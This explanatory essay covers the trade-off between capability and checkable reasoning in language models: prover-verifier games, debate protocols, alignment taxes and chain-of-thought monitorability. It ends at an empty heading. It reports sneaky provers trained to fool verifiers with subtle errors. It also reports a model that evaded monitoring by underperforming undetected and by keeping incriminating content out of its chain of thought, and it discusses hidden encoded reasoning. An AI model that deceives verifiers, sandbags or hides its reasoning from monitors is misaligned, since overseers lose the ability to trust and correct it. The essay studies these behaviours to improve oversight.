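# How much capability to give up for AI reasoning that a weaker overseer can check

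## What is being traded, and how it is measured

In AI research, checkable reasoning is reasoning that lets a person or a weaker AI system decide whether to accept a stronger system's answer. Developers can train a language model (a program that generates text, such as the one behind ChatGPT) only to get answers right, or they can also train it to give reasons that a less capable person or system can check. Adding this second goal sometimes lowers accuracy or takes more computing time or money. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the checker gains from the reasons.

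*When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of the trade. It tested models that write out their working before they answer, using problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, translated into ten other languages. The researchers told each model which language to work in. One mid-sized model used the requested language only 46% of the time; when told to work in French, it nearly always worked in English. The researchers then began the model's working with a sentence in the requested language and let it continue from there. This raised its use of the requested language to 98% but lowered its accuracy from 26% to 17%.

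Suppose a reader who knows only French gets the model's answers to 100 of these problems, none of which she could solve herself. At those average figures, the model gets 26 right when left to reason in English, but she can't tell which ones. It gets only 17 right when made to reason in French, but she can read how it reached each answer. If reading the reasoning lets her reject a hypothetical nine in ten of the 83 wrong answers while keeping all the right ones, she ends up with 17 right answers and about 8 wrong ones, which is a much more reliable set than 26 right and 74 wrong. If reading doesn't help her reject any, she has lost nine right answers and gained nothing.

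The loss varies by task. On grade-school problems, the same model's score went from 70% to 72% when it worked in the requested language. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, blocked a Chinese model from switching to English when it worked on Chinese questions. This lowered its accuracy by 5.6 percentage points on one standard set of mathematics problems but raised it on questions from the Chinese college entrance examination.

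Unreadable reasoning tends to appear as a side effect when training rewards only the final answer. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, with an added reward only for correct formatting, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a model only for correct answers to grade-school problems. The model began to write longer solutions and solve each problem several times over, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as the training went on.

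In this research, the *prover* is the system that gives an answer and reasons for it. The *verifier* is the small model, program or person that reads the reasons and accepts or rejects the answer. The *overseer* is the person or system that must decide whether to accept the output. The French reader is both overseer and verifier, but a company that uses a small model to screen a large model's output is an overseer with a separate verifier. "Weaker" means unable to produce the answer oneself. A model's *chain of thought* is the text it writes while working towards an answer.

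### Completeness and soundness

An overseer can depend on a verifier that has two properties. One is *completeness*, which means that the verifier accepts correct solutions. Suppose a shop has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and sells 5 pencils, and a prover is asked how many are left. The prover writes that 3 × 12 = 36 and 36 − 5 = 31. A verifier that rejected this solution because it expected the boxes to be counted one by one would be incomplete.

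*Soundness* means that the verifier rejects wrong solutions, including those written to persuade. Suppose the prover writes instead that 3 × 12 = 36, that 3 × 5 = 15, and that 36 − 15 = 21. The arithmetic is correct, but the prover has misread "sells 5 pencils" as 5 from each box, so a verifier that checks only the arithmetic will accept the solution. Kirchner and colleagues trained "sneaky" provers to write wrong solutions that a verifier would accept, and the flaws it missed included mistakes in turning words into equations.

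Either property is worthless alone. A verifier that accepts everything is complete, and one that rejects everything is sound. *Checkability* requires both.

Published definitions of completeness and soundness differ in ways that matter for the trade. Kirchner and colleagues' definition of completeness requires the prover to always be right and the verifier to accept what it writes. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object that a model can be wrong on some problems and still give checkable solutions to the others, so they require only that the verifier accept correct solutions. Their definition is more useful here because it keeps accuracy, which a developer may have to give up, separate from the measure of what the developer gets in return. For soundness, Kim and Lee require the verifier to reject any wrong solution, while Kirchner and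 colleagues require it to withstand only provers of the same family as the honest one, arguing that these are the systems the overseer is asking for answers.

No trained verifier meets either standard perfectly. Experimenters can report a *false acceptance rate*, the share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, but they can compute it only on the wrong solutions they have collected or generated. A low rate shows that the verifier withstood the attacks they tried, but Kirchner and colleagues say there is no simple way to show that it would withstand all others.

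### Three senses of checkable reasoning

People who ask for checkable reasoning may want reasoning that is enough to confirm the answer, that a reader can follow, or that shows what the model is doing. Reasoning that meets one of these demands may not meet the others.

An overseer can sometimes confirm an answer without following the reasoning behind it. If a machine gives two factors of a 200-digit number, the overseer can check them by multiplying, and the machine doesn't need to show any working. The terms completeness and soundness apply to this kind of checking.

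In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have a language model grade how easily a reader can follow the text of a chain of thought, from 0 (gibberish) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). This grade, called *legibility*, does not depend on correctness, so confused reasoning that goes down wrong paths can still score 4. A separate grade, *coverage*, measures whether the text includes all the necessary steps. A chain of thought in a language the reader does not know can have full coverage but no legibility.

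Other papers use "legibility" for different quantities. Kirchner and colleagues call a solution legible if a reader would spot its errors. They measured this by how accurately people judged solutions under time limits, which brings it close to confirming. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) measures length, repetition and changes of direction, and also tests whether a weaker model can continue a half-finished chain of thought. A clear, short solution with one well-hidden mistake would do well on Emmons and colleagues' rubric but badly on Kirchner and colleagues' timed test. A claim that a method "improves legibility" therefore means little without the measure used.

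A model's written reasoning may not show what the model is doing, because the text is distinct from the computation that produces it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies a model learns in training as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* when it matches the computation behind the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists three ways it can fail to match. The model may have settled on the answer first and written the justification afterwards. It may need to write text in order to do more computation, but the words may not reflect that computation. Or it may carry information in its choice of words that no ordinary reader would notice.

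Each failure has its own test. To detect justification after the fact, experimenters add a hint to the question and check whether a model that was swayed by the hint mentions it. To find out whether the written steps matter, they alter the steps and check whether the answer changes. To look for hidden content, they reword the steps and check whether accuracy drops. Emmons and colleagues hold that faithfulness can't be measured directly, because nobody can yet interpret a model's computation as a train of reasoning. They prefer to assess *monitorability*, which is how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour from what it can see, such as the chain of thought.

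It is easy to construct examples where a chain of thought satisfies one of these senses but not another. A model that has memorised an answer may write out a correct textbook derivation. A reader can use the derivation to confirm the answer, but won't learn how the model got it. A model facing a multiple-choice question may instead write that it is picking an option at random. Emmons and colleagues give this chain of thought full marks for coverage because it reports all the model's reasoning, but it gives the reader no reason to believe the answer.

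Current systems also show this separation. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind as saying that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models, although its chain of thought remains "legible". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which as of September was the most capable model the company had broadly released, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected.

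The properties are often correlated. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training aimed at faithfulness alone also raised legibility scores, by 1.5 points on average. But an overseer can check whether an answer is true without faithful reasoning, and needs faithful reasoning only if it suspects the system of working towards something other than its task.

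### Putting a price on the loss

The usual terms for what is given up come from Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), a blog post written when Leike led safety work at OpenAI. An *alignment tax* is any capability lost, or any extra effort, money or time spent, to make an AI system do what people intend. A *performance tax* is a drop in the system's score on some capability after that work. A *development tax* is the effort and expense of the work, such as researchers' time, computing and payment for human feedback. Leike roughly guessed that this tax for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, was 5 to 20% of the cost of developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. A *time-to-deployment tax* is delay, which was about nine months for GPT-3.

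Making reasoning checkable can incur all of them. The fall from 26% to 17% on competition problems is a performance tax. Training a verifier, and a sneaky prover to make it harder to fool, adds development work. It also adds delay when the rounds of training must run in sequence, as in Kirchner and colleagues' method.

Percentages of accuracy are hard to compare with money, so Leike proposed converting them into extra computing. If the aligned model needs T% more computing at the time of use to match the old model's score, the tax is T%. One way to use extra computing is *best-of-n*, which means drawing n answers to the same question and keeping the best. If the aligned model always needs the best of 2 answers to match the old model's single answer, it uses twice the computing, and the tax is 100%.

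Leike's other example is a model that needs the best of 4 answers on 10% of tasks, for which the post gives a tax of 4 × 10% = 40%. A reader corrects this in a comment on *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes*, a forum post that reproduces the passage. The model uses four times the compute on 10% of tasks and the usual amount on the other 90%, so the total is 4 × 10% + 1 × 90% = 130% of the original, a tax of 30%. The 40% figure counts all four answers as extra, though the old model would have produced one of them anyway. Counted that way, always taking the best of 2 would be a 200% tax instead of 100%. In general, when a share f of tasks needs n answers each, the tax is f × (n − 1).

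Converting a loss of accuracy into extra computing relies on two assumptions, which the competition problems illustrate. Suppose every attempt in the requested language has an independent 17% chance of being right, and a right answer is always picked out when there is one. Two attempts then succeed 31% of the time (1 − 0.83²). To get back to 26%, the model needs a second attempt on about 64% of the problems, so a loss of nine percentage points becomes a 64% tax. Neither assumption is safe. A model tends to fail again on the problems it has just failed, and if it cannot solve some of them at all, more attempts will not help. An overseer who cannot solve the problem also needs a good verifier to pick well, so the extra computing needed for checkable reasoning depends partly on how checkable the answers already are.

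Taxes can also be negative. Leike notes that alignment training sometimes improves benchmark scores. On the Chinese examination questions, a restriction that made the working more readable also made it more accurate.

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, credits Leike's taxonomy, notes that the term still had no mathematical definition, and proposes one. It treats safety and each capability as directions in the space of a model's internal states. For a single capability at an angle α to safety, the tax rate is cos²α, which is zero when the directions are perpendicular and one when they lie along the same line. Young interprets a rate of one as meaning that any gain in safety reduces capability. But squaring removes the sign, so the rate is also one when the two directions point the same way, in which case safety and capability would rise together. The definition also assumes that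 safety is a single direction, and whether checkability is one is unknown. For now, the practical measures are differences in score and in computing. Two of these are the *legibility tax*, the accuracy lost when developers train a model to be checkable as well as correct, and the *monitorability tax*, the extra computing or lost capability that a developer accepts to get more monitorable reasoning. How large a tax is tolerable depends on the use, and Leike thought that a very large one would be tolerable for some uses.

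### Why mathematics is evidence

Since 1976, when a computer carried out part of the proof of the four-colour theorem, mathematicians have repeatedly had to decide, as an overseer does, whether to accept proofs that no one person can check. Like the French reader, their referees often have to judge an argument they could not have produced. The cases are old enough to show how long the checking took, how much work it required and which errors came to light. Mathematics is a favourable setting because a proof is either valid or not, and a delay of some years seldom hurts anyone. But it is a poor guide to faithfulness, because a proof's validity does not depend on how its author found it, so mathematicians have rarely needed to ask how a proof was found.

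## Theory: what a weak checker can verify, and what it asks of the prover

A weak verifier can judge a strong prover's work when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute or two, however long it took to solve. Computer scientists say a yes-or-no problem is in the class *NP* if every "yes" has a *certificate*, which is evidence that a verifier can check in *polynomial time*. Polynomial time means that the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In the earlier example of the 200-digit number, the two factors are a certificate that it is not prime.

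A prover that solved the problem by finding a certificate only has to give it to the checker. But many claims have no obvious certificate. Nobody knows a general way to give a short certificate that a large puzzle has no solution, and whether a move wins a game may depend on every possible reply.

### Freivalds' test

A verifier that can make random choices can quickly check some claims even without a certificate. Multiplying two 1000 × 1000 matrices (tables of numbers) A and B by the usual method takes a billion multiplications, a thousand for each of the million entries in the product. If a prover claims that the product is a matrix C, the verifier can check the claim without redoing the work, using a method Rusins Freivalds published in 1977.

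The verifier flips a coin 1,000 times to make a column t of zeros and ones. It multiplies B by t, multiplies A by the result, and multiplies C by t. Each step takes a million multiplications, so a round takes three million. If C is the right product, A(Bt) equals Ct for every t, so the verifier always accepts. If C is wrong, the two differ for at least half of the possible columns.

A 2 × 2 case is small enough to check in full. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover's answer C has 51 instead of 50. There are four possible columns t. For t = (0, 1), A(Bt) is (22, 50) and Ct is (22, 51), so the verifier catches the error. It also catches it for t = (1, 1), where the results are (41, 93) and (41, 94). For (0, 0) and (1, 0), the verifier misses the error because the wrong entry is multiplied by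 0.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the general argument. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has a nonzero entry, say in row j and column k. Suppose the verifier has flipped every coin except the k-th. That coin decides whether the verifier adds the entry to the j-th number in Dt. The two possible totals differ, so at most one is zero. The verifier therefore misses the error with probability at most 1/2.

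Twenty rounds with fresh coin flips take 60 million multiplications, 6% of the number needed to redo the product, and miss an error with probability at most 1/2²⁰, just under one in a million. This bound holds however capable the prover is, as long as it fixes C before the verifier flips the coins. A prover given t in advance could write a wrong C that passes.

The prover does no extra work here, and the verifier does little. The test works well because a single wrong entry affects the result for half of all possible columns. In most arguments, however, an error is visible only at the step where it occurs, so a verifier that checks other steps will miss it.

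### What interactive proofs demand of the prover

In an *interactive proof*, a verifier questions a prover that it doesn't trust. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover should be able to convince it of a false one, except with small probability. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that IP = PSPACE, which means that a polynomial-time verifier, by questioning a prover with unlimited computing power, can settle exactly the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponential time. For example, a verifier far too slow to search a board game with a limited number of moves can still check the prover's claim about who wins with perfect play.

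Shamir's method turns the claim into one about polynomials and has the verifier ask for their values at random points. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so an error shows up almost everywhere, as it does in Freivalds' test. A prover that starts from a false claim will therefore almost certainly end up with one that the verifier can refute directly. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) cites a similar result, the PCP theorem, which lets a prover rewrite the solution to any NP problem so that the verifier can make a meaningful check by reading just three randomly chosen bits.

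The drawback of Shamir's method is that it assumes a prover with unlimited computing power. A skilled game-playing program may find a winning move after examining a tiny fraction of the possible games, but to prove by this method that the move wins, it would need to know the outcomes of all the others. A developer who accepted only proved answers would lose every answer that the model could find but lacked the computing power to prove.

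*Doubly efficient* proofs limit the prover to polynomial time and require the verifier to be much faster still, ideally taking little longer than it needs to read the problem. Cryptographers designed them for customers who rent computing from a company they don't trust. But they apply only to tasks with an exact mathematical definition, so they can't verify whether a passage in a contract is fair. Theorists represent human judgement as an *oracle*, which the prover and verifier can consult but can't look inside. Brown-Cohen et al. point out that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem are false for computations that consult oracles.

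### Debate

Adding a second prover avoids this obstacle. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. The original version can also handle every problem in PSPACE, and it still works with an oracle. However, the honest debater may need exponential time.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues reduced the honest side's work in 2023. In their protocol with *cross-examination*, one model writes out every step of a computation, the other disputes one step, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation of T steps, the honest side needs time proportional to T × log T (log T is about 20 for a million steps), even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the computation is.

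One example is a review of whether caffeine helps students learn. One model leaves out a study, estimating that three in four people would find a serious flaw in it. If the other model disputes this, human raters look at that study alone, and the first model wins if about three-quarters of them find a serious flaw. Because people's judgements vary, the amount of work depends on K, a measure of how far small shifts in judgement can move the final result. The number of questions the judge asks people and the debaters' work both grow with K². Once K reaches about the square root of T, the debate no longer saves human effort.

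In a debate, the judge can check a long calculation by reading very little of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that log₂ m + 3 bits are enough for a calculation of m elementary operations. With about a billion operations, the judge reads 30 bits to learn which one the second debater disputes, then 3 more for its claimed result and two inputs. But the first debater must first write out the results of all the operations, and the paper assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

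Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate also needs two models of equal ability, one of them truthful, and that developers may not have such a pair. They return to a single prover and instead assume that the result stays the same if a small fraction of the human judgements change. Suppose a calculation uses 10,000 judgements and its result can withstand errors in 1% of them. A prover that wants to change the result must falsify more than 100, so 300 random spot checks would miss all the false ones less than 5% of the time. The actual protocols are more elaborate, partly because they have to stop the prover from giving inconsistent answers to different questions. Some form of the assumption is necessary, because a verifier has to check every judgement if the result depends on every one, and earlier work had already proved that no single-prover method covers all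 computations with an oracle.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Cross-examination relies on the honest side naming the wrong step, which it can't always do. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a debater that breaks a problem into many smaller ones and answers all but one correctly, in such a way that neither side can feasibly find the wrong answer. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

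The paper's example is a debate over whether a 600-digit number, which is the product of two large primes, is itself prime. A dishonest debater claims it is, divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into a million ranges, and asserts for each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these assertions is false. The honest debater can run a fast test which shows that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal a factor, so the honest debater can't tell which assertion is false. Here the judge could settle the matter by running the same test. An ordinary long argument may have no such shortcut, and the judge then sees one debater with a detailed case and another who insists there is a mistake somewhere.

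*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* partly solves this problem by having the opponent estimate the probability that each small answer is right, so it no longer has to find the wrong one. The 2023 protocol avoids the problem by assuming that the prover can write out an argument that a person could check from beginning to end, given enough time. Its log T overhead is therefore relative to the length of that argument, and the model's own reasoning may be much shorter. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that when an AI system can judge reasoning in a short form, the version that a human can judge may be too long for the system to produce. For a developer, this difference in length may matter far more than the log T overhead.

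### The prover-verifier game

The protocols so far specify what each party should do, but a language model has to learn its behaviour from rewards, so we also need to know whether any set of rewards leads to checkable reasoning. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies this for yes-or-no problems. The verifier is rewarded for being right, and the prover for getting the verifier to answer "yes", even when the correct answer is "no". In one task, the verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learned to look there. When there was no plus, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it.

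The game works as intended when the verifier commits to a rule before it sees the problem and the prover then responds to that rule. If the prover has to fix its strategy first, the verifier can learn to read any informative message and will confidently answer "no" to the false claims. The prover's loss function penalizes this so heavily that the prover does best to send messages that reveal nothing. If both choose at once, they can get stuck with a verifier that ignores the prover and a prover that gains nothing by being informative.

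Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to problems with many possible answers. Their prover plays two roles. As the *helpful* prover it should write right solutions that convince the verifier, and as the *sneaky* prover it should write wrong ones that do. Let v(z) be the verifier's score for a solution z, between 0 and 1, and let c(z) be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Write h for the helpful solution and s for the sneaky one. Averaged over all problems, the rewards are:

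Verifier: R_V = −½ [l(v(h), c(h)) + l(v(s), c(s))]

Prover: R_P = ½ [r(v(h), c(h)) + r(v(s), 1 − c(s))]

The penalty l is zero only when the verifier's score matches the truth. The second number inside r is 1 if the prover did what its role requires and 0 if it didn't. The function r must give any solution that does the assigned job a higher reward than any that doesn't, and among solutions that do the job, it must give a higher reward to those the verifier scores higher. One simple rule is to make the reward equal to the verifier's score if the prover did its job and −1 otherwise. In the problem about the shop with 31 pencils left, a sneaky solution that arrives at 21 and scores 0.9 gets a reward of 0.9, while a sneaky solution that arrives at 31 gets −1, however convincing it is.

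Their Theorem 1 covers the version in which the verifier moves first and its strategy accounts for the prover's best response. In this version, the three strategies are in equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing strategy, exactly when completeness and soundness hold. Completeness here has Kirchner and colleagues' stronger meaning, which also requires the helpful prover to always be right.

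Completeness and soundness produce an equilibrium because no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The helpful prover is always right and always gets a score of 1, the maximum. The sneaky prover can only get a score of 0 for its wrong solutions, but switching to right ones would lower its reward. The verifier makes no mistakes, so it cannot improve.

Conversely, suppose the players are in equilibrium and the verifier's penalty is zero. If the helpful prover were wrong on some problem, it could gain by switching to a right solution. If it were right but the verifier gave it less than full marks, the penalty would not be zero. If some wrong solution could score above zero, the sneaky prover would gain by submitting it, because the zero penalty means its current wrong solutions all score zero. Each case contradicts these assumptions, so both properties hold.

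The most questionable step in the proof is assuming a zero penalty, which amounts to assuming that a perfect verifier is available. Anil and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, as do Kim and Lee in their proof of a similar theorem for a version with a separate translator model. Without it the theorem fails. For example, a verifier might be so weak that it can only give every solution the same score. If half the solutions are right and half are wrong, it does best to score them all 0.5. The helpful prover writes right solutions, the sneaky prover writes wrong ones, and no player can gain by changing strategy. This is an equilibrium with neither completeness nor soundness. A developer needs to know whether a particular small model is strong enough to check a particular large one, and can't learn this from the theorem.

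Real models also break the assumptions about the prover:

- The theorem allows the prover to be any deterministic rule that assigns solutions to problems, so a prover that is wrong can always switch to being right. A language model's output is partly random, and some problems are beyond it.
- The prover must find the best possible response. Training improves a model in small steps and may never come across a wrong solution that would fool the verifier, so a verifier can have a penalty of zero and still be unsound. Kirchner and colleagues have no guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium, and the reward that worked best in their experiments violates the theorem's conditions.
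- Both rewards depend on c(z), so the developer must know the right answers during training. Overseers most need checkable reasoning on problems whose answers they don't know, and there they have to hope that what the models learned carries over.

Another limit is that c(z) depends only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches 31 pencils through two errors that cancel out counts as right. Even perfect soundness in this game would therefore protect an overseer from wrong answers, but not from bad arguments for right ones.

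### A checker who makes mistakes

All of this assumes that the verifier carries out its checks correctly, which a person won't always do. For a human reviewer, Zhang and colleagues need three numbers for each application: the highest probability q that a false claim passes a check done correctly, the lowest probability c that the person does the check correctly, and the lowest probability a that an honest model gives an adequate reply. A false claim then passes a round with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). The reviewer rejects the claim after any failed check and accepts it once enough checks have passed to bring the chance of accepting a false claim below a chosen limit. A true claim passes all n rounds with probability at least (a × c)ⁿ.

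Human error affects soundness and completeness very differently. If a person carries out 20 rounds of Freivalds' test with c = 0.99 and the model always replies adequately, the probability of accepting a wrong product is only about 1.2 in a million. But the guaranteed chance of accepting a right one falls to 82%, because a single mistake can lead the person to reject it. Adding checks makes a review sounder but less complete, so the review must be long enough to be acceptably sound and short enough to be acceptably complete, and sometimes no length is both.

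Zhang and colleagues work through a 20 × 20 matrix product, aiming to accept at most 5% of false claims and reject at most 10% of true ones. On their assumptions about human reliability, exactly five rounds meet both targets. They assume that a person multiplying the matrices directly would be right only about 94% of the time, which misses the first target. The comparison depends on that guess, because direct multiplication would also meet both targets if it were half as taxing.

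Their other example is a conference timetable with 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two places at once. A conflict may violate only one requirement, so a random check has a 1 in 100 chance of finding it. A reviewer who gets nine checks in ten right would need 332 passed checks to reach the 5% target, and would almost certainly make a mistake during them. Checking each requirement once would be far better. Random checking works well for matrices because each check exposes an error half the time.

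The three numbers must hold at every point in every possible conversation, including one where the model gives accurate replies designed to confuse the reader. An average success rate isn't enough. Nobody has yet measured suitable values for people.

### What only measurement can supply

None of these results predicts how much capability a particular model would lose on a particular task. The debate theorems give the number of steps a prover needs only up to an unknown constant factor, and they assume the prover can already produce a checkable argument. Theorem 1 describes where training would end if everything went perfectly. A legibility tax arises because rewarding a network for convincing a verifier changes which problems it gets right, and none of these theorems predicts the size of that change.

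The benefit is just as hard to predict. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 defended its answers to multiple-choice questions while a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, challenged them and decided whether to accept them. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones. An overseer who relied on Haiku would have gained a good deal on the science questions but nothing on the harder ones.

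## Training experiments: the accuracy lost when a model must convince a weaker verifier

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues became the first to measure a legibility tax. They trained a model on grade-school word problems in two ways, one rewarding only right answers and the other also requiring the model to convince a much smaller one. As Kim and Lee read the results, the first version solved about 80% of the test problems and the second about 60%, a tax of about 20 percentage points. OpenAI's own summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that training for checkability raised accuracy half as much as training for correctness. These figures imply that the model solved about 40% of the problems before either kind of training.

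The prover and the verifier were both GPT-4-family models, lightly trained on mathematical text that included human-written solutions. The researchers used ChatGPT to add to the set of problems. A program compared each final answer with the known one.

### Rounds of training

In each round of checkability training, the researchers first trained the verifier on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to half of the problems. The verifier learned to score a right solution above a wrong one to the same problem.

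They then trained the prover on the other half of the problems, using the prompt to assign it the helpful or the sneaky role at random. In the sneaky prompt, they presented the task as a "study aid", asked for a subtle flaw, and warned of negative feedback if the flaw was too obvious. The round ended when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as well as the helpful prover's right ones.

The researchers then added the new solutions to the verifier's training data, reset both models to their starting state and began the next round. The verifier therefore trained on the tricks that had fooled it in the previous round, and the sneaky prover had to find new ones.

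The flaws became smaller over the rounds. In one solution from round 3, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The sneaky prover divided 1,150 by 400 and wrote 3.25 instead of 2.875. It rounded this up to 4 gallons and concluded that each flatmate pays $100, when they need only 3 gallons and should pay $75 each. The rest of the solution is correct, so a reader who doesn't redo the division will accept it.

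To test whether the verifier was really becoming harder to fool, Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against it, using three different rewards. A verifier trained with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood all three attacks after the first round, for as long as the researchers kept trying. Two of the attacks kept working until round 4 against a verifier trained with a thousandth of the prover's compute.

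### The reward that worked

The reward that worked best in practice violates Theorem 1's condition, which requires every solution that does its assigned job to earn more than any that doesn't. For each problem, the prover writes a batch of solutions, and the training program subtracts the batch's average score from each solution's score. A solution whose adjusted score is above zero earns that score if it did its job and loses the same amount if it didn't. A solution whose adjusted score is zero or below loses 1, whether its answer is right or wrong.

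Here is how the rule works for a made-up batch of four solutions:

| Score after subtracting the average | Answer | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | right | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.4 | wrong | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| −0.2 | right | −1 | −1 |
| −1.2 | wrong | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the wrong solution in the second row loses less than the right solution in the third. The reward therefore weights convincing the verifier more heavily than being right, which is one plausible source of the lost accuracy.

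The researchers also tried a reward that follows the theorem, giving a solution its score if it did its job and −2 otherwise. Training went worse, and the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool. They attribute this to the two roles soon developing different styles, which let the verifier spot a sneaky solution without checking the mathematics. As evidence, they trained a very small model to guess which role had produced a solution. Under the reward that follows the theorem, this model could tell the roles apart throughout training. Under the reward in the table, it was almost always right at the end of the first round but did little better than chance in the last.

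### What people could check

In the main test on people, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements. Each had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was right, without scratch paper or a calculator. They saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, and nobody told them how they were doing. The researchers left out the results of four contractors who did no better than chance.

The contractors could reliably judge solutions from the model before either kind of training. OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness, and took longer. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where an overseer most needs to catch mistakes. With checkability training, the contractors became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the starting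 model's, although the prover now solved many more problems.

The wrong solutions in this test were the helpful prover's own mistakes. People judged the sneaky prover's solutions only in an earlier pilot, with ten contractors and a one-minute time limit. The contractors saw the training rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. The contractors caught fewer of the sneaky solutions in later rounds. Checkability training may therefore have made honest mistakes easier for people to see while also making the model better at deceiving them. The evidence that the training helps people is much stronger for helpful provers than for sneaky ones.

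The contractors also differed from the overseers who most need this kind of help. They could presumably have solved the grade-school problems themselves with more time, so their disadvantage came mainly from the 45-second limit. The experiment does not test whether solutions that convince a small model would help a reader who could not solve the problem even in a week.

### The size of the verifier

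Kirchner and colleagues varied the verifier's size, measured by the computing used in its initial training. The method worked when the verifier's initial training used between about 1/1000 and 1/60 as much computing as the prover's, and it failed in two ways outside this range.

With a verifier at 1/10,000, training was unstable and produced poor provers. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The prover filled a paragraph with promises to introduce "useful notations" and "useful concepts", then gave the father's age as 385 dollars instead of 45. A verifier this small may be unable to check solutions at all, so the prover would gain nothing by writing good ones.

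When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but its solutions were hard to read. The verifier also did not become harder to fool over the rounds. The researchers suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model that resembles it.

These results are less firm than the range suggests. The researchers tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for a verifier at 1/1000 and used the same mixture for the other sizes, so better settings might have improved the results at those sizes. The human judgements for the equal-sized verifier come from the flawed pilot. Still, a developer can't assume that a stronger verifier gives more readable solutions, because a strong verifier may accept an argument that a person can't follow.

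Another option is to write the verifier by hand, as Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues did in *Models that prove their own correctness* (2024). As Zhang and colleagues explain, these *self-proving models* learn to convince a fixed program that queries them about each answer. The program must reject wrong answers from every possible prover, so there is no learned verifier to fool. This works only where somebody can write such a program, and nobody has a reliable one for checking whether an equation matches an English word problem.

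### How much the 20 points mean

The 20-point loss is the difference in accuracy between the ends of two training runs. Earlier in its run, before it reached 80%, the model trained only for correctness was less accurate but easier to read. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped training at one of these earlier stages, but knew of no principled way to choose which. Checkability training gained nothing over stopping early if this model was as legible when it reached 60% as the checkable prover was at the end, but gained a good deal if the model was already hard to read by then. Tests with people at more points along the run would settle this, but the main experiment used only two, after 3,000 and 7,000 steps.

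Two features of the method may have made the accuracy loss larger than necessary. First, the helpful and sneaky provers were the same network with different prompts, and the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round. The researchers suspect that learning to be wrong in one role interfered with being right in the other. Second, the prover had to work out the answer and justify it in the same text. Solving a problem often involves false starts and rough notes that help the solver but not the reader. Kirchner and colleagues therefore say their measurement may be too pessimistic, and suggest letting one model solve the problem freely and training another to write up the result.

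Other limits make the figure hard to apply elsewhere. The experiment used one set of easy problems whose solutions follow fairly standard patterns, and training needed a known correct answer to every problem. Some judgements are also hard to justify in words. People recognise faces easily, for example, but can't explain how they do it well enough for someone else to check.

### Writing up the solution afterwards

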